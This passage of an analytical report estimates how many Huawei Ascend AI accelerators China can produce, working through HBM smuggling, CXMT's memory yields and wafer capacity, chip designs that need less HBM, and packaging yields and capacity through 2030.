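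Epoch AI has good reasons to treat this estimate as speculative. One is that a memory distributor's revenue can rise because prices go up as well as because it sells more memory. DRAM prices rose by about 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Grunewald and Akula, so an analyst using an older baseline could mistake a general price rise for smuggling.

The price of $15 per gigabyte also looks out of date for late 2026. Stan reports that a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 GB, $15 per gigabyte comes to $360 to $540 per unit, which fits the older price, but the new price is $110 to $170 per gigabyte. At the new price, $180 million would buy enough memory for about 7,000 to 11,000 950DTs. The distributor probably receives much less than the street price, so the real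 number should be higher, but it could still be well below 80,000.

The type of memory the smugglers supplied is also unclear. Epoch AI assumes HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, but SemiAnalysis described CoAsia's shipments as HBM2E. If the 2025 memory was HBM2E, it could go straight into 910Cs, as Epoch AI's calculation requires. If it was HBM3, it may not have worked in a chip built for HBM2E, because the two have different interfaces. Huawei might then have kept it for the 950DT, and the memory for 150,000 910Cs would be enough for 200,000 of the 96 GB version. Any HBM2E supplied in 2026 would not suit the 950DT, and the same number of gigabytes would make about 60,000 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs.

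These errors mostly affect a middle estimate. The bigger problem for an upper bound is that revenue from two companies doesn't capture smuggling through anyone else.

#### The trade in 2026

In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar method. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres, according to Stan's summary. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Travellers carry them across the border in bags and cars. Technicians in mainland workshops then melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away.

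Many smuggled stacks crack or warp during removal, so a count of them needs to include an extra yield for removal. Nobody has published that yield. If a third of the stacks broke, for example, three smuggled stacks would count as two from the stockpile.

The Information says the full extent of the trade is unclear. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or company names. The report is good evidence that the method exists, especially since it matches the earlier allegations, but it provides no quantity to use in the count.

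Law enforcement has not supplied one either. The American cases Fortune describes concern finished Nvidia chips and the servers that contain them. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, over the alleged server scheme. He has pleaded not guilty. Investigators also stopped alleged attempts to smuggle ten supercomputers with H100s and a batch of 50 H200s. Smuggled finished chips add to the number of accelerators in use in China without adding to the number China makes.

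### When the stockpile runs out

A stockpile is easier to bound than a flow. Once analysts know roughly how much memory China had at the end of 2024, misjudging one month's chip production does not change how many chips Huawei can make from that memory in total. After the stockpile runs out, production depends on how much memory Chinese factories and smugglers supply each month, which analysts have to estimate again every year.

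Unseen supply also matters more as the stockpile shrinks. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for Huawei in 2025 is equivalent to about 1.5 million of the older 16 GB stacks. That is 14% of Huawei's original 10.4 million stacks, but more than half of the 2.8 million left at the start of 2026. If chips made earlier in 2024 also used the stockpile, the remainder would be closer to 0.8 million stacks, and smuggling on the same scale would be nearly twice that amount.

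Huawei seems to expect foreign memory to keep arriving. It has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, according to the report that Stan summarises. The old stockpile is unlikely to supply that chip, because most of it is HBM2E, which is already too slow for the 950DT. If the report is right, Huawei must have either a separate stock of newer memory that analysts have missed or a substantial continuing supply. The HBM that Huawei already ships under its own name, whose maker Downing could not identify, may come from the same source.

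World HBM production only loosely limits smuggling. By the end of 2025, four American chip designers were using 97% of the world's HBM, leaving 3% for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will take 52% of world output and have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. On those figures, 3% of world output would be enough for about a million 950DTs. Smugglers could not get all of it, because legitimate buyers need some, but Epoch AI's scenario of 80,000 units uses less than a tenth of that. Actual smuggling could be several times larger than in this scenario without causing an obvious shortage elsewhere.

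Street prices may be the best public sign of whether the flow is keeping up with demand. The price of a unit of HBM3E has jumped from several hundred dollars to $4,000, which suggests that the flow is falling short, although HBM has also become scarcer worldwide. Customs data are less useful, because the packages reach Hong Kong under the export code for processors and then cross the border in private luggage. The companies that package the memory have better information, and Grunewald and Akula recommend that the American government warn them to look for orders that combine advanced memory with a processor in a way that makes the memory easy to remove. Analysts could count stacks from records of such orders, which they cannot do from a distributor's revenue.

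## Chinese-made memory and chip designs that need less HBM

Apart from smuggling, Huawei has two ways to keep making accelerators once its stockpile of imported HBM runs out: use HBM made in China or design chips that need less of it. Chinese HBM adds to the supply counted in the input bound, while a redesign reduces the HBM needed per chip. Both are hard to measure from outside. Forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 range from about 1.5 million to 7 million stacks.

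### From DRAM wafers to stacks

The number of working stacks from a batch of wafers is:

stacks = W × n × f ÷ h × b

- W is the number of DRAM wafers that the maker assigns to HBM.
- n is the number of candidate dies on each wafer.
- f is the front-end yield, the fraction of dies that pass testing on the wafer.
- h is the number of DRAM dies in a stack.
- b is the back-end yield, the fraction of assembled stacks that work.

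Each stack also needs a base die, which sits at the bottom and routes signals in and out. The formula assumes there are enough base dies.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts the front-end yield of CXMT's eight-high HBM3 at about 35% and the back-end yield at about 70%, for a combined yield of roughly 25%. The article does not give a die size. If each die were 110 square millimetres, about the footprint of the older stacks in a 910C, a wafer would hold about 579. At a 35% yield, 203 of those dies would work, enough for 25 stacks, and about 18 of the stacks would survive assembly.

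The true number is probably lower. The smaller version of the Ascend 950DT needs 24 GB stacks, so each of the eight dies in a stack has to hold 3 GB. CXMT's older process would need a larger die for that than its rivals' processes do. A die of 145 square millimetres would give about 13 stacks per wafer.

Taller stacks are harder to make. If 70% of eight-high stacks work, each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-high stacks would work, and thinner dies and more heat would probably reduce that further.

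Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, explains some of the losses. CXMT has reportedly had trouble with a new transistor design that other memory makers adopted at the same stage. It is also reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method of joining the dies, which heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with resin. SK Hynix developed its resin with a Japanese supplier over several years and has exclusive rights to it, so CXMT would need to develop its own with another supplier.

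### How many wafers go to HBM

Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's capacity in wafer starts per month at the end of each year:

| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The HBM share is small partly because HBM is currently less profitable for CXMT than ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. Wang and colleagues expect the HBM share to rise mainly because the Chinese government wants AI chips and can pressure CXMT.

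The extra tools that HBM needs and poor yields limit China's HBM output more tightly than the supply of DRAM wafers does. If CXMT used its entire end-of-2026 DRAM capacity for HBM, it could make 55 to 76 million stacks a year, at 13 to 18 stacks per wafer. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

Those tools may not hold CXMT back for long. According to Zakaria, the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura already sell machines that can etch the vertical channels. Sources disagree about whether export controls cover the machines that bond the dies. Zakaria says they do not, while Patel and colleagues say they cover advanced bonders from the Korean firm Hanmi, but that CXMT could run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. The HBM column in the table is therefore best seen as a forecast of what CXMT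 and the government will choose to do, and it could be too low if they move faster.

### Why forecasts for 2026 differ

Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million HBM stacks from CXMT in 2026, while The Substrate forecasts 7 million. Epoch AI counts finished chips instead of stacks, and estimates 240,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT, made with HBM from CXMT and XMC.

To compare the three, we can convert Epoch AI's chips back into stacks. At four stacks each, 240,000 working chips contain 960,000 stacks. If 20% of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, Huawei would need 1.2 million. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, so CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks and XMC 140,000.

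Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis are therefore fairly close on memory, at 1.4 million and 2 million stacks from CXMT. Their chip counts look even closer, but partly by coincidence. SemiAnalysis divided its 2 million stacks by the eight in each 910C and got 250,000 to 300,000 units for all of China. The lower figure assumes no packaging losses, and the higher one would need 2.4 million stacks. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about allocation and packaging, 2 million CXMT stacks would be enough for Huawei to make 300,000 950DTs, and 7 million for 1,050,000.

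#### The timing of the wafers

Timing can explain most of the gap between 2 million and 7 million. SemiAnalysis's figure of 30,000 wafers a month is for the end of 2026, and a wafer that enters the fab in autumn will not be in a finished chip by December. The table shows how many wafers could contribute to chips finished in 2026 under different assumptions:

| Assumption about CXMT's HBM lines | Wafers | Stacks at 13 to 18 per wafer |
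|---|---|---|
| 30,000 wafers a month all year | 360,000 | 4.7 to 6.5 million |
| A steady rise from 5,000 to 30,000 a month during 2026 | 210,000 | 2.7 to 3.8 million |
| The same rise, with five months from wafer start to finished chip | 106,000 | 1.4 to 1.9 million |

The last row counts wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, and assumes that HBM starts rose steadily from zero to 5,000 a month during 2025. Its total is 3.4 times smaller than the first row's. If CXMT started almost no HBM wafers before December 2025, the total falls to 86,000 wafers, 4.2 times smaller than the first row's. Epoch AI's fourfold cut from the same two adjustments is between these results. Without those adjustments, Epoch AI would have forecast nearly a million 950DTs.

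The forecast of 7 million stacks is close to the first row. To reach it, CXMT would need about 19 stacks per wafer if it started 30,000 HBM wafers every month. With only 106,000 wafers, it would need 66 stacks per wafer, an overall yield above 90% even with the smaller die. SK Hynix, the market leader, yields about 70%. So 7 million stacks would require far more HBM wafers early in the year than SemiAnalysis's series implies.

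Epoch AI's adjustments are reasonable, because Wang and colleagues say CXMT will reach the 2026 figure by the end of the year, and chips take time to make. The length of the lag is less certain. If it were three months instead of five, 142,000 wafers would count, about a third more.

The same adjustments matter much less in 2027 and 2028, because the HBM lines grow more slowly relative to their size. In each of those years, the adjustments reduce the number of useful wafers by a factor of about 1.7. In the series above, the number of wafers that become finished chips rises from 106,000 in 2026 to 385,000 in 2027 and 726,000 in 2028.

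An upper bound for 2026 has to allow for a faster start and better yields. Suppose CXMT reached 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of June, so that 155,000 wafers counted toward the 2026 total. With the smaller die and an overall yield of 40%, those wafers would provide about 4.5 million stacks, enough for 1.1 million 950DTs across China if every package worked. That yield is generous, since Zakaria cites experts who thought CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not exceed 40% until the second half of 2026.

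### CXMT's progress with HBM3 and HBM3E

Reports from mid-2026 suggest that actual output was well below that bound. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce a stable supply of eight-high HBM3 and might skip it in favor of the faster HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, the making of early batches before the process is fully proven, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

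In late October Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. This fits the August report if the earlier batches were for testing and samples. Reuters' sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, in line with SemiAnalysis's 25% for HBM3. They may have meant only the yield of dies on the wafer, in which case a 70% back-end yield would lower the overall yield to between 14% and 21%.

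With a five-month lag, HBM wafers started in November or December would not be in finished accelerators until April or May 2027. Any Chinese HBM in 2026's 950DTs therefore has to come from HBM3, early HBM3E batches or a custom product. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 units seems somewhat optimistic for 2026, given CXMT's trouble with HBM3 and Downing's finding that no Chinese company had HBM in volume. A delay of a few months would push many of these chips into 2027 but would not change the longer trend much.

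CXMT's willingness to start production at such low yields is evidence of the shortage, since a company in a normal market would probably wait until it had fixed the process. Reuters reported that CXMT's HBM3E would probably cost more than foreign equivalents, but that Chinese AI chip companies could not get enough advanced memory to increase production.

If CXMT raised its overall yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get 2.8 times as many HBM stacks from the same wafers. Forecasts based only on wafer capacity could miss this increase.

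### CXMT's accounts as evidence

CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (2026). The listing documents contain much more information about the company than outsiders had before, but little about HBM. About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM for computers, servers and phones, according to Wang and colleagues. The prospectus does not mention HBM, and it assigns the planned proceeds of 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) to production lines, DRAM technology and research, with no separate HBM project.

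The revenue breakdown sets a rough limit on HBM sales in 2025. CXMT's revenue that year was about $8.6 billion, so the remaining 1% was $86 million. If all of that came from HBM at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory, CXMT would have sold about 5.7 million gigabytes. That is 240,000 stacks of 24 GB or 360,000 of 16 GB. The wafer series suggests an even smaller number, since few of the wafers started in 2025 could have become finished stacks that year.

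This check will work less well for 2026 because CXMT's revenue from ordinary DRAM is growing fast. Wang and colleagues expect its total revenue to exceed $50 billion. One per cent of that is $500 million, enough to buy about 1.4 million 24 GB stacks at the same price. CXMT could therefore sell all the HBM needed for Epoch AI's estimate and still report that 99% of its revenue came from other products. At a higher HBM price, the same number of stacks would be easier to see in the accounts.

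The prospectus lists no HBM project, but this is weak evidence that CXMT is not expanding HBM production. The company may have other money for it, or packaging partners may pay for part of the equipment. CXMT also has good reason to avoid drawing attention to a product that American controls target. Xinfeng, a packaging and testing company next to CXMT's main fab, gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Its accounts could show whether CXMT is sending out more work, but not how much of that work is HBM.

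### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950 would use two kinds of "proprietary" HBM, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. According to Converge Digest, the 950PR uses HiBL, which is cheaper, and the 950DT uses HiZQ, which is faster. Huawei has not named the manufacturer of either.

CXMT is the obvious candidate to supply the DRAM for HiZQ. Wang and colleagues expect it to make custom HBM with Huawei that reaches higher speeds by departing from the industry's standard designs. If CXMT is the supplier, the wafer count above already includes HiZQ. If the DRAM comes from another Chinese fab or from foreign suppliers, it has to be added to the count.

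The 950DT's published memory speed is 4 terabytes per second across four stacks, so each has to provide about 1. A standard HBM3 stack reaches about 0.82, and four of them would provide only 3.3. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Ordinary CXMT stacks may therefore be too slow for the 950DT's full specification. In that case, Huawei would have to use a faster custom design or foreign HBM3E, or accept a lower speed than it advertised. Tests of 950DTs on sale could help distinguish between these possibilities.

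Huawei is also researching a more ambitious design. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a paper that Huawei will present at a chip conference in February 2027. The design joins five layers directly, copper to copper, and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. It is unclear whether the design is related to the memory in current Ascends.

Huawei's method is unlikely to be a large source of memory supply yet. It bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into dies, so Huawei cannot select good dies before stacking. If each layer has a yield y, the chance that all five layers in a stack work is y⁵. At the 35% yield that SemiAnalysis estimates for CXMT's HBM dies, only 0.5% of stacks would work. At 90%, 59% would work, before counting any bonding failures. Spare circuits that replace faulty ones would improve these results, but the method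 still needs much better wafers than CXMT seems to make for HBM.

### The 950PR avoids HBM

Huawei can already make many accelerators without standard HBM. Its Ascend 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Epoch AI thinks that if the chip does not use LPDDR, CXMT may have designed a custom DRAM for it. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips that year. A production limit calculated from HBM stacks would not count any of these 950PRs.

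Ordinary DRAM is very unlikely to limit the 950PR. At 13 stacks of 24 GB, an HBM wafer from CXMT yields about 310 GB of usable memory. An ordinary DRAM wafer provides more than three times as many bits, so 1,000 GB per wafer is a reasonable round figure. At 128 GB each, the 750,000 units need 96 million GB, or about 96,000 wafers. That is 8,000 wafers a month, less than 3% of CXMT's average capacity in 2026. A tenth of its capacity would be enough for nearly 3 million units before packaging losses. Other buyers would get less DRAM during a shortage, but the government could arrange that much more easily than it could raise HBM yields.

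For chips like the 950PR, the limit on production therefore comes from logic or packaging instead of memory.

#### What the chip gives up

The effect of the 950PR's slower memory depends on the task. A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory again.

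Both versions of the 950 can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip does two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, so it has to do 625 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, which means processing about 310 tokens together. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, so it needs to process only 125 tokens together.

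Prefill easily meets either requirement because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens, but decode for one user handles only one token at a time and meets neither. If the chip has to read 50 GB of weights for each token, a 950PR can generate at most 32 tokens per second for that user, and a 950DT at most 80.

Operators can improve this by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, the KV cache, and sharing the weights does not reduce that work. Slow memory therefore most affects long conversations and models that write long chains of reasoning. It also slows reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many answers for the training process to score. For these reasons, Patel and colleagues argued that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models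 and large-scale services.

That seems too strong for a chip that handles only part of inference. An operator can use 950PRs for prefill and pass the results to 950DTs or 910Cs for decode. Nvidia also sells a chip with nearly the same specifications, the RTX Pro 6000, which matches the 950PR's memory bandwidth and peak 4-bit speed. But the argument still holds for the whole system, because once there are enough 950PRs to handle the prompts, more of them add little unless Huawei can also supply more chips with fast memory.

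HBM supply therefore still limits the number of accelerators that are good at decode, but it no longer limits the total. An estimate of Chinese production should report these accelerators separately from the rest, because the 950PR and 950DT are useful for different things.

### The 950DT needs fewer stacks

The 950DT has half as many HBM stacks as the 910C but no less bandwidth, because each newer stack is about two and a half times as fast. The smaller version of the 950DT has a quarter less memory capacity than the 910C. This leaves less room on each chip for users' conversations, and a large model has to be spread over more chips, which requires more communication between them.

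Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the 96 GB version in 2026. Shorter memory stacks explain this version's specifications better than the other possibility Epoch considers, a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack switched off. Switching off a stack would leave 108 GB and reduce memory bandwidth to 3 terabytes per second, but Huawei lists both versions at 4 terabytes per second. CXMT is also more likely to be able to make shorter stacks than taller ones.

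Choosing the 144 GB version reduces the number of chips that can be made, because it uses twelve dies per stack instead of eight and more of its stacks fail. With the yields calculated above, the memory dies for 240,000 of the lower-capacity chips would be enough for only about 134,000 of the 144 GB chips.

Huawei could save more HBM by designing chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Nvidia is considering less memory for its Rubin Ultra chip because of the shortage. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 show no further move to slower memory, but plans can change when a component is scarce. Putting more logic in each chip would also use more of SMIC's wafers, so SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit on production.

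### How much HBM China could have by 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only HBM from CXMT and XMC, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. CXMT would have about 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity by then, according to Wang and colleagues. Huawei's share of computing power would be much lower than that because CXMT gets fewer working stacks from each wafer, some of its memory goes to other companies, and Nvidia's chips do much more computing per gigabyte of memory.

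Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. If it also raises HBM's share of that capacity from 9% to about 30%, it would produce ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Other companies, including XMC, JHICC and SwaySure, would probably add to this. By some estimates, China's total DRAM capacity will reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030.

Epoch AI uses a more optimistic figure of 2 million wafers a month, with 30% for HBM. That gives 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's output in 2028. Nvidia will probably make more in 2030, so the percentage for that year would be lower.

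This scenario depends heavily on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030, and that the chip has 384 GB of HBM and eight times the 4-bit speed of the 950. If its 8-bit speed is also eight times the 950's, each chip would equal about four H100s, and the scenario's total would be 3 to 4.5 million chips. If each chip had half as much memory, the same HBM would be enough for twice as many chips and twice as much computing power, provided that SMIC could supply the logic. With 384 GB per chip but 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month instead of 2 million, the total would fall to about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

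The quality of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. Zakaria expects CXMT to be able to use DUV scanners to make DRAM good enough for HBM4, as the American company Micron did. The base die is harder to make, because the best HBM4 uses advanced logic for it. CXMT could use a 12-nanometre base die instead, but the memory would be slower. The next generation, HBM4E, would be difficult to make without EUV machines. China could therefore have a lot of HBM by 2030 and still need more stacks per chip than Nvidia to reach the same speed.

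## Packaging capacity and losses in final assembly

A packaging plant has to join the memory to the logic, whether China makes that memory or imports it. Losses at this step lower the bound from every other input, and the number of packages that the plants can start each month sets a separate bound.

### How a package fails

Much of the public information about this work in China comes from SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangyin. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014, according to Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026), and SMIC later sold its stake.

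The plant first covers one face of each die with microbumps, tiny metal posts that carry signals. SJ Semiconductor's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), gives a minimum bump width of 12 micrometres and a minimum spacing of 20 micrometres, with up to hundreds of thousands of bumps on one die. A machine sets the dies face down on the interposer and solders them in place. The plant also grinds the back of the interposer to expose the copper in the vertical channels. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each on its base.

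The bumps have to line up and connect. The materials also expand by different amounts when heated, so a large interposer tends to warp, which can pull joints apart or crack the silicon. The plant tests dies beforehand to avoid mounting bad ones, but it cannot test the joints until the parts are soldered together. A failure at that point can scrap the logic and memory already attached, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes for Nvidia's chips.

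Packaging yield falls as the number of parts in a package rises. If each part has the same independent probability q of being attached successfully, a package with n parts works with probability qⁿ. An Ascend 910C has ten parts (two logic dies and eight HBM stacks), so an 80% packaging yield means that each part succeeds 97.8% of the time. At that rate, the Ascend 950DT, which has eight parts (four logic and input-output dies and four HBM stacks), would have a yield of about 84%.

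### What a 75% yield costs

If Huawei has tested parts for 1 million 910Cs and 75% of the packages work, it gets 750,000 accelerators. The 250,000 failed packages waste 500,000 good logic dies and 2 million good HBM stacks. To get a million accelerators, Huawei would need parts for 1.33 million.

Memory accounts for most of the value lost. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, 2 million 16 GB stacks cost $480 million. The logic dies would cost $85 million at the roughly $170 each that Sophgo paid TSMC. The memory is also much harder to replace. In Epoch AI's countdown of the imported stockpile, failed packages use up 1.5 million stacks.

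These calculations assume that any failure makes the whole package unsellable. Huawei may be able to sell a package with one failed memory stack as a cheaper model, which would make the effective yield higher than the share of perfect packages.

### Where the yield figures come from

The 75% figure is the best supported. CSIS's industry sources said in early 2025 that roughly 75% of 910Cs were surviving packaging, as Zafar reported. The estimate is specific to the 910C and comes from people in the industry, but they were anonymous and the yield may have improved since.

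Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield is a modelling assumption. It is reasonable as an average over a period that runs into 2026, since a plant normally loses fewer packages as it gains experience. A 70% yield would be a pessimistic case. The 70% yield that Wang and colleagues give for CXMT applies to stacking DRAM dies into HBM, an earlier step with its own losses.

The table applies the three yields to Epoch AI's model of 2026. The stockpile column assumes Huawei got 80% of the imported HBM and leaves out smuggling. The last column includes all of Epoch AI's memory sources and holds its figure of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs fixed, because that number comes from a reported shipping plan.

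| Packaging yield | Accelerators from parts for 1 million | 910Cs from what remained of the stockpile | All Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700,000 | 150,000 | 1.31 million |
| 75% | 750,000 | 220,000 | 1.41 million |
| 80% | 800,000 | 280,000 | 1.50 million |

Lowering the yield from 80% to 70% removes about 190,000 accelerators, although half of the total does not change. Most of the drop comes from the stockpile, because a lower yield also means Huawei wasted more memory in earlier years. Holding the 950PR fixed is fairly safe. If it really has no HBM, a failed package wastes none, and Huawei can make up the loss by starting more packages while it has spare logic dies.

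### Public figures on Chinese capacity

2.5D packaging places dies side by side on an interposer. SJ Semiconductor earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from it in 2024, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a summary of the company's prospectus. DIGITIMES reports that the company has received orders from Huawei. Its accounts are therefore the closest thing to a public record of packaging for Huawei's Ascend chips.

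The most useful capacity figure in SJ Semiconductor's prospectus is for an expansion, an 8.4 billion yuan project that will add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging when complete. A second project will add 4,000 wafers a month for stacking chips vertically, which current Ascend chips do not need. The larger project has been on Jiangsu province's list of major projects since 2023, so some of its lines may already be running. Some of its capacity is for a different kind of package used in phone processors, and the prospectus summary does not give the split.

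For other companies, the announcements are mostly about money:

- JCET plans to spend 7.8 billion yuan on a plant in Shanghai, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026).
- Forehope, a smaller company based in Yuyao, plans to spend 10.3 billion yuan on a factory there, according to Yicai's *China's Forehope Electronic Pops After Unveiling Plan for USD1.5 Billion High-End Chip* (2026).
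- SJ Semiconductor began building two further projects in May and June 2026, worth 9.8 billion and 10 billion yuan.

TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counted nearly ten major projects announced between May and July, together worth almost 40 billion yuan. The four projects above total 37.9 billion yuan, so they would make up nearly all of TrendForce's total if it included them.

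JCET's 7.8 billion yuan would buy capacity for about 15,000 wafers a month at the cost per wafer in SJ Semiconductor's prospectus. This estimate is very rough because some of the money may go to other kinds of packaging. None of the plants announced in mid-2026 is likely to add much capacity before 2027. Tongfu's accelerator work is as hard to separate from its other business as JCET's is, and all these figures would omit any lines that Huawei runs through private affiliates.

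### From interposer wafers to accelerators

A plant processes interposers on 300-millimetre wafers, so the number of packages per wafer depends on the interposer's area. In a 910C, the two logic dies cover about 1,330 square millimetres, and the eight HBM stacks, at about 110 each, add 880. Allowing for gaps between the parts, a reasonable estimate for the interposer is 2,500 square millimetres, or 50 by 50 millimetres. SJ Semiconductor can make silicon interposers up to about three times the 858 square millimetres that a scanner can expose at most at once. That limit is about 2,570, just enough for this interposer.

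The formula used for logic dies is too inaccurate for pieces this large, but they can be counted on a grid. A five-by-five grid without its four corner squares fits on the wafer and gives 21 packages. The fit is so tight that 52-millimetre squares would not work, and the simplest alternative would be a four-by-four grid of 16. The calculations below use 16 for the 910C, but a strict upper bound should use at least 21. If Huawei gave each logic die and its four stacks a separate, smaller interposer, the wafer could hold parts for even more packages.

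The 950DT is smaller, with compute dies and HBM covering about 1,240 square millimetres. The input-output dies and gaps might bring that to 1,600, or 40 by 40 millimetres. Six rows of six fit on a wafer if the four corners are left out, which gives 32 packages. The 950PR probably needs less area, because its memory seems to sit outside the interposer, but the table lists the same 32 for it.

| Accelerator | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Packages started, at 80% yield | Packages per wafer | Wafers per month |
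|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 540,000 | 16 | 2,800 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 400,000 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 940,000 | 32 | 2,400 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | | about 6,300 |

For comparison, TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 such wafers a month at the end of 2025.

The same method gives a rough minimum for packaging capacity in 2025. If SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 Ascends for that year is right, and a 910B takes half the area of a 910C, the plants that packaged them processed an average of about 4,700 wafers a month. Epoch AI expects the number of Ascends to nearly double in 2026, but the packaging work would grow by only about a third because the new chips are smaller.

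### Could packaging be the limit?

Packaging probably won't limit China's AI chip production in 2026. SJ Semiconductor's 16,000 additional wafers a month would be two and a half times what Epoch AI's forecast requires. Half of that expansion would be enough, but it is unclear how much of it is already running.

SJ Semiconductor's revenue is a second test. Its multi-chip packaging revenue rose from 745 million yuan in 2023 to 2.08 billion in 2024, then reached 1.78 billion in the first half of 2025. If the second half of 2025 was similar, revenue grew by about 70% that year, close to the 59% growth in Ascend shipments in SemiAnalysis's figures. But revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 2.6% higher than a year earlier.

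Full production lines or a shortage of parts to package could explain the slow growth. SJ Semiconductor reports that core materials for multi-chip packaging were in tight supply. It doesn't name the materials or say that they slowed growth, but it would be more likely to mention capacity if full lines were its main problem. If the materials include HBM, this supports Epoch AI's assumption that memory is the input that limits production.

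SJ Semiconductor's revenue may also be barely growing because smaller packages bring in less money each, or because rivals are taking some of the work. Some customers also supply their own interposers, which lowers the price the company charges. Even so, such slow growth is somewhat hard to reconcile with a forecast that Ascend production will nearly double, unless much of the increase comes in the second half of the year.

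If China gets much more HBM, packaging could run out before logic does. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, one SMIC wafer provides 32 good 910C dies, enough for 16 packages, which fill one packaging wafer. If Ascend received the 20,000 SMIC wafers a month in Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, China would need about 20,000 packaging wafers a month to use all the dies. For the 950, it would need 16,000 to 26,000, depending on the defect density. That is at least as much as SJ Semiconductor's whole expansion. If packaging were the limit, bounds based on HBM would still hold, but they would be looser than necessary.

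Future Ascends will also need more packaging per chip. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20%. Most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. If a package with eight parts has an 84% yield, one with sixteen would have about 70% at the same success rate per part, and fewer of the larger packages would fit on a wafer. SJ Semiconductor has developed a process for packages six times the largest area a scanner can expose at once, but has not yet put it into volume production.

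### Why packaging is the hardest input to observe

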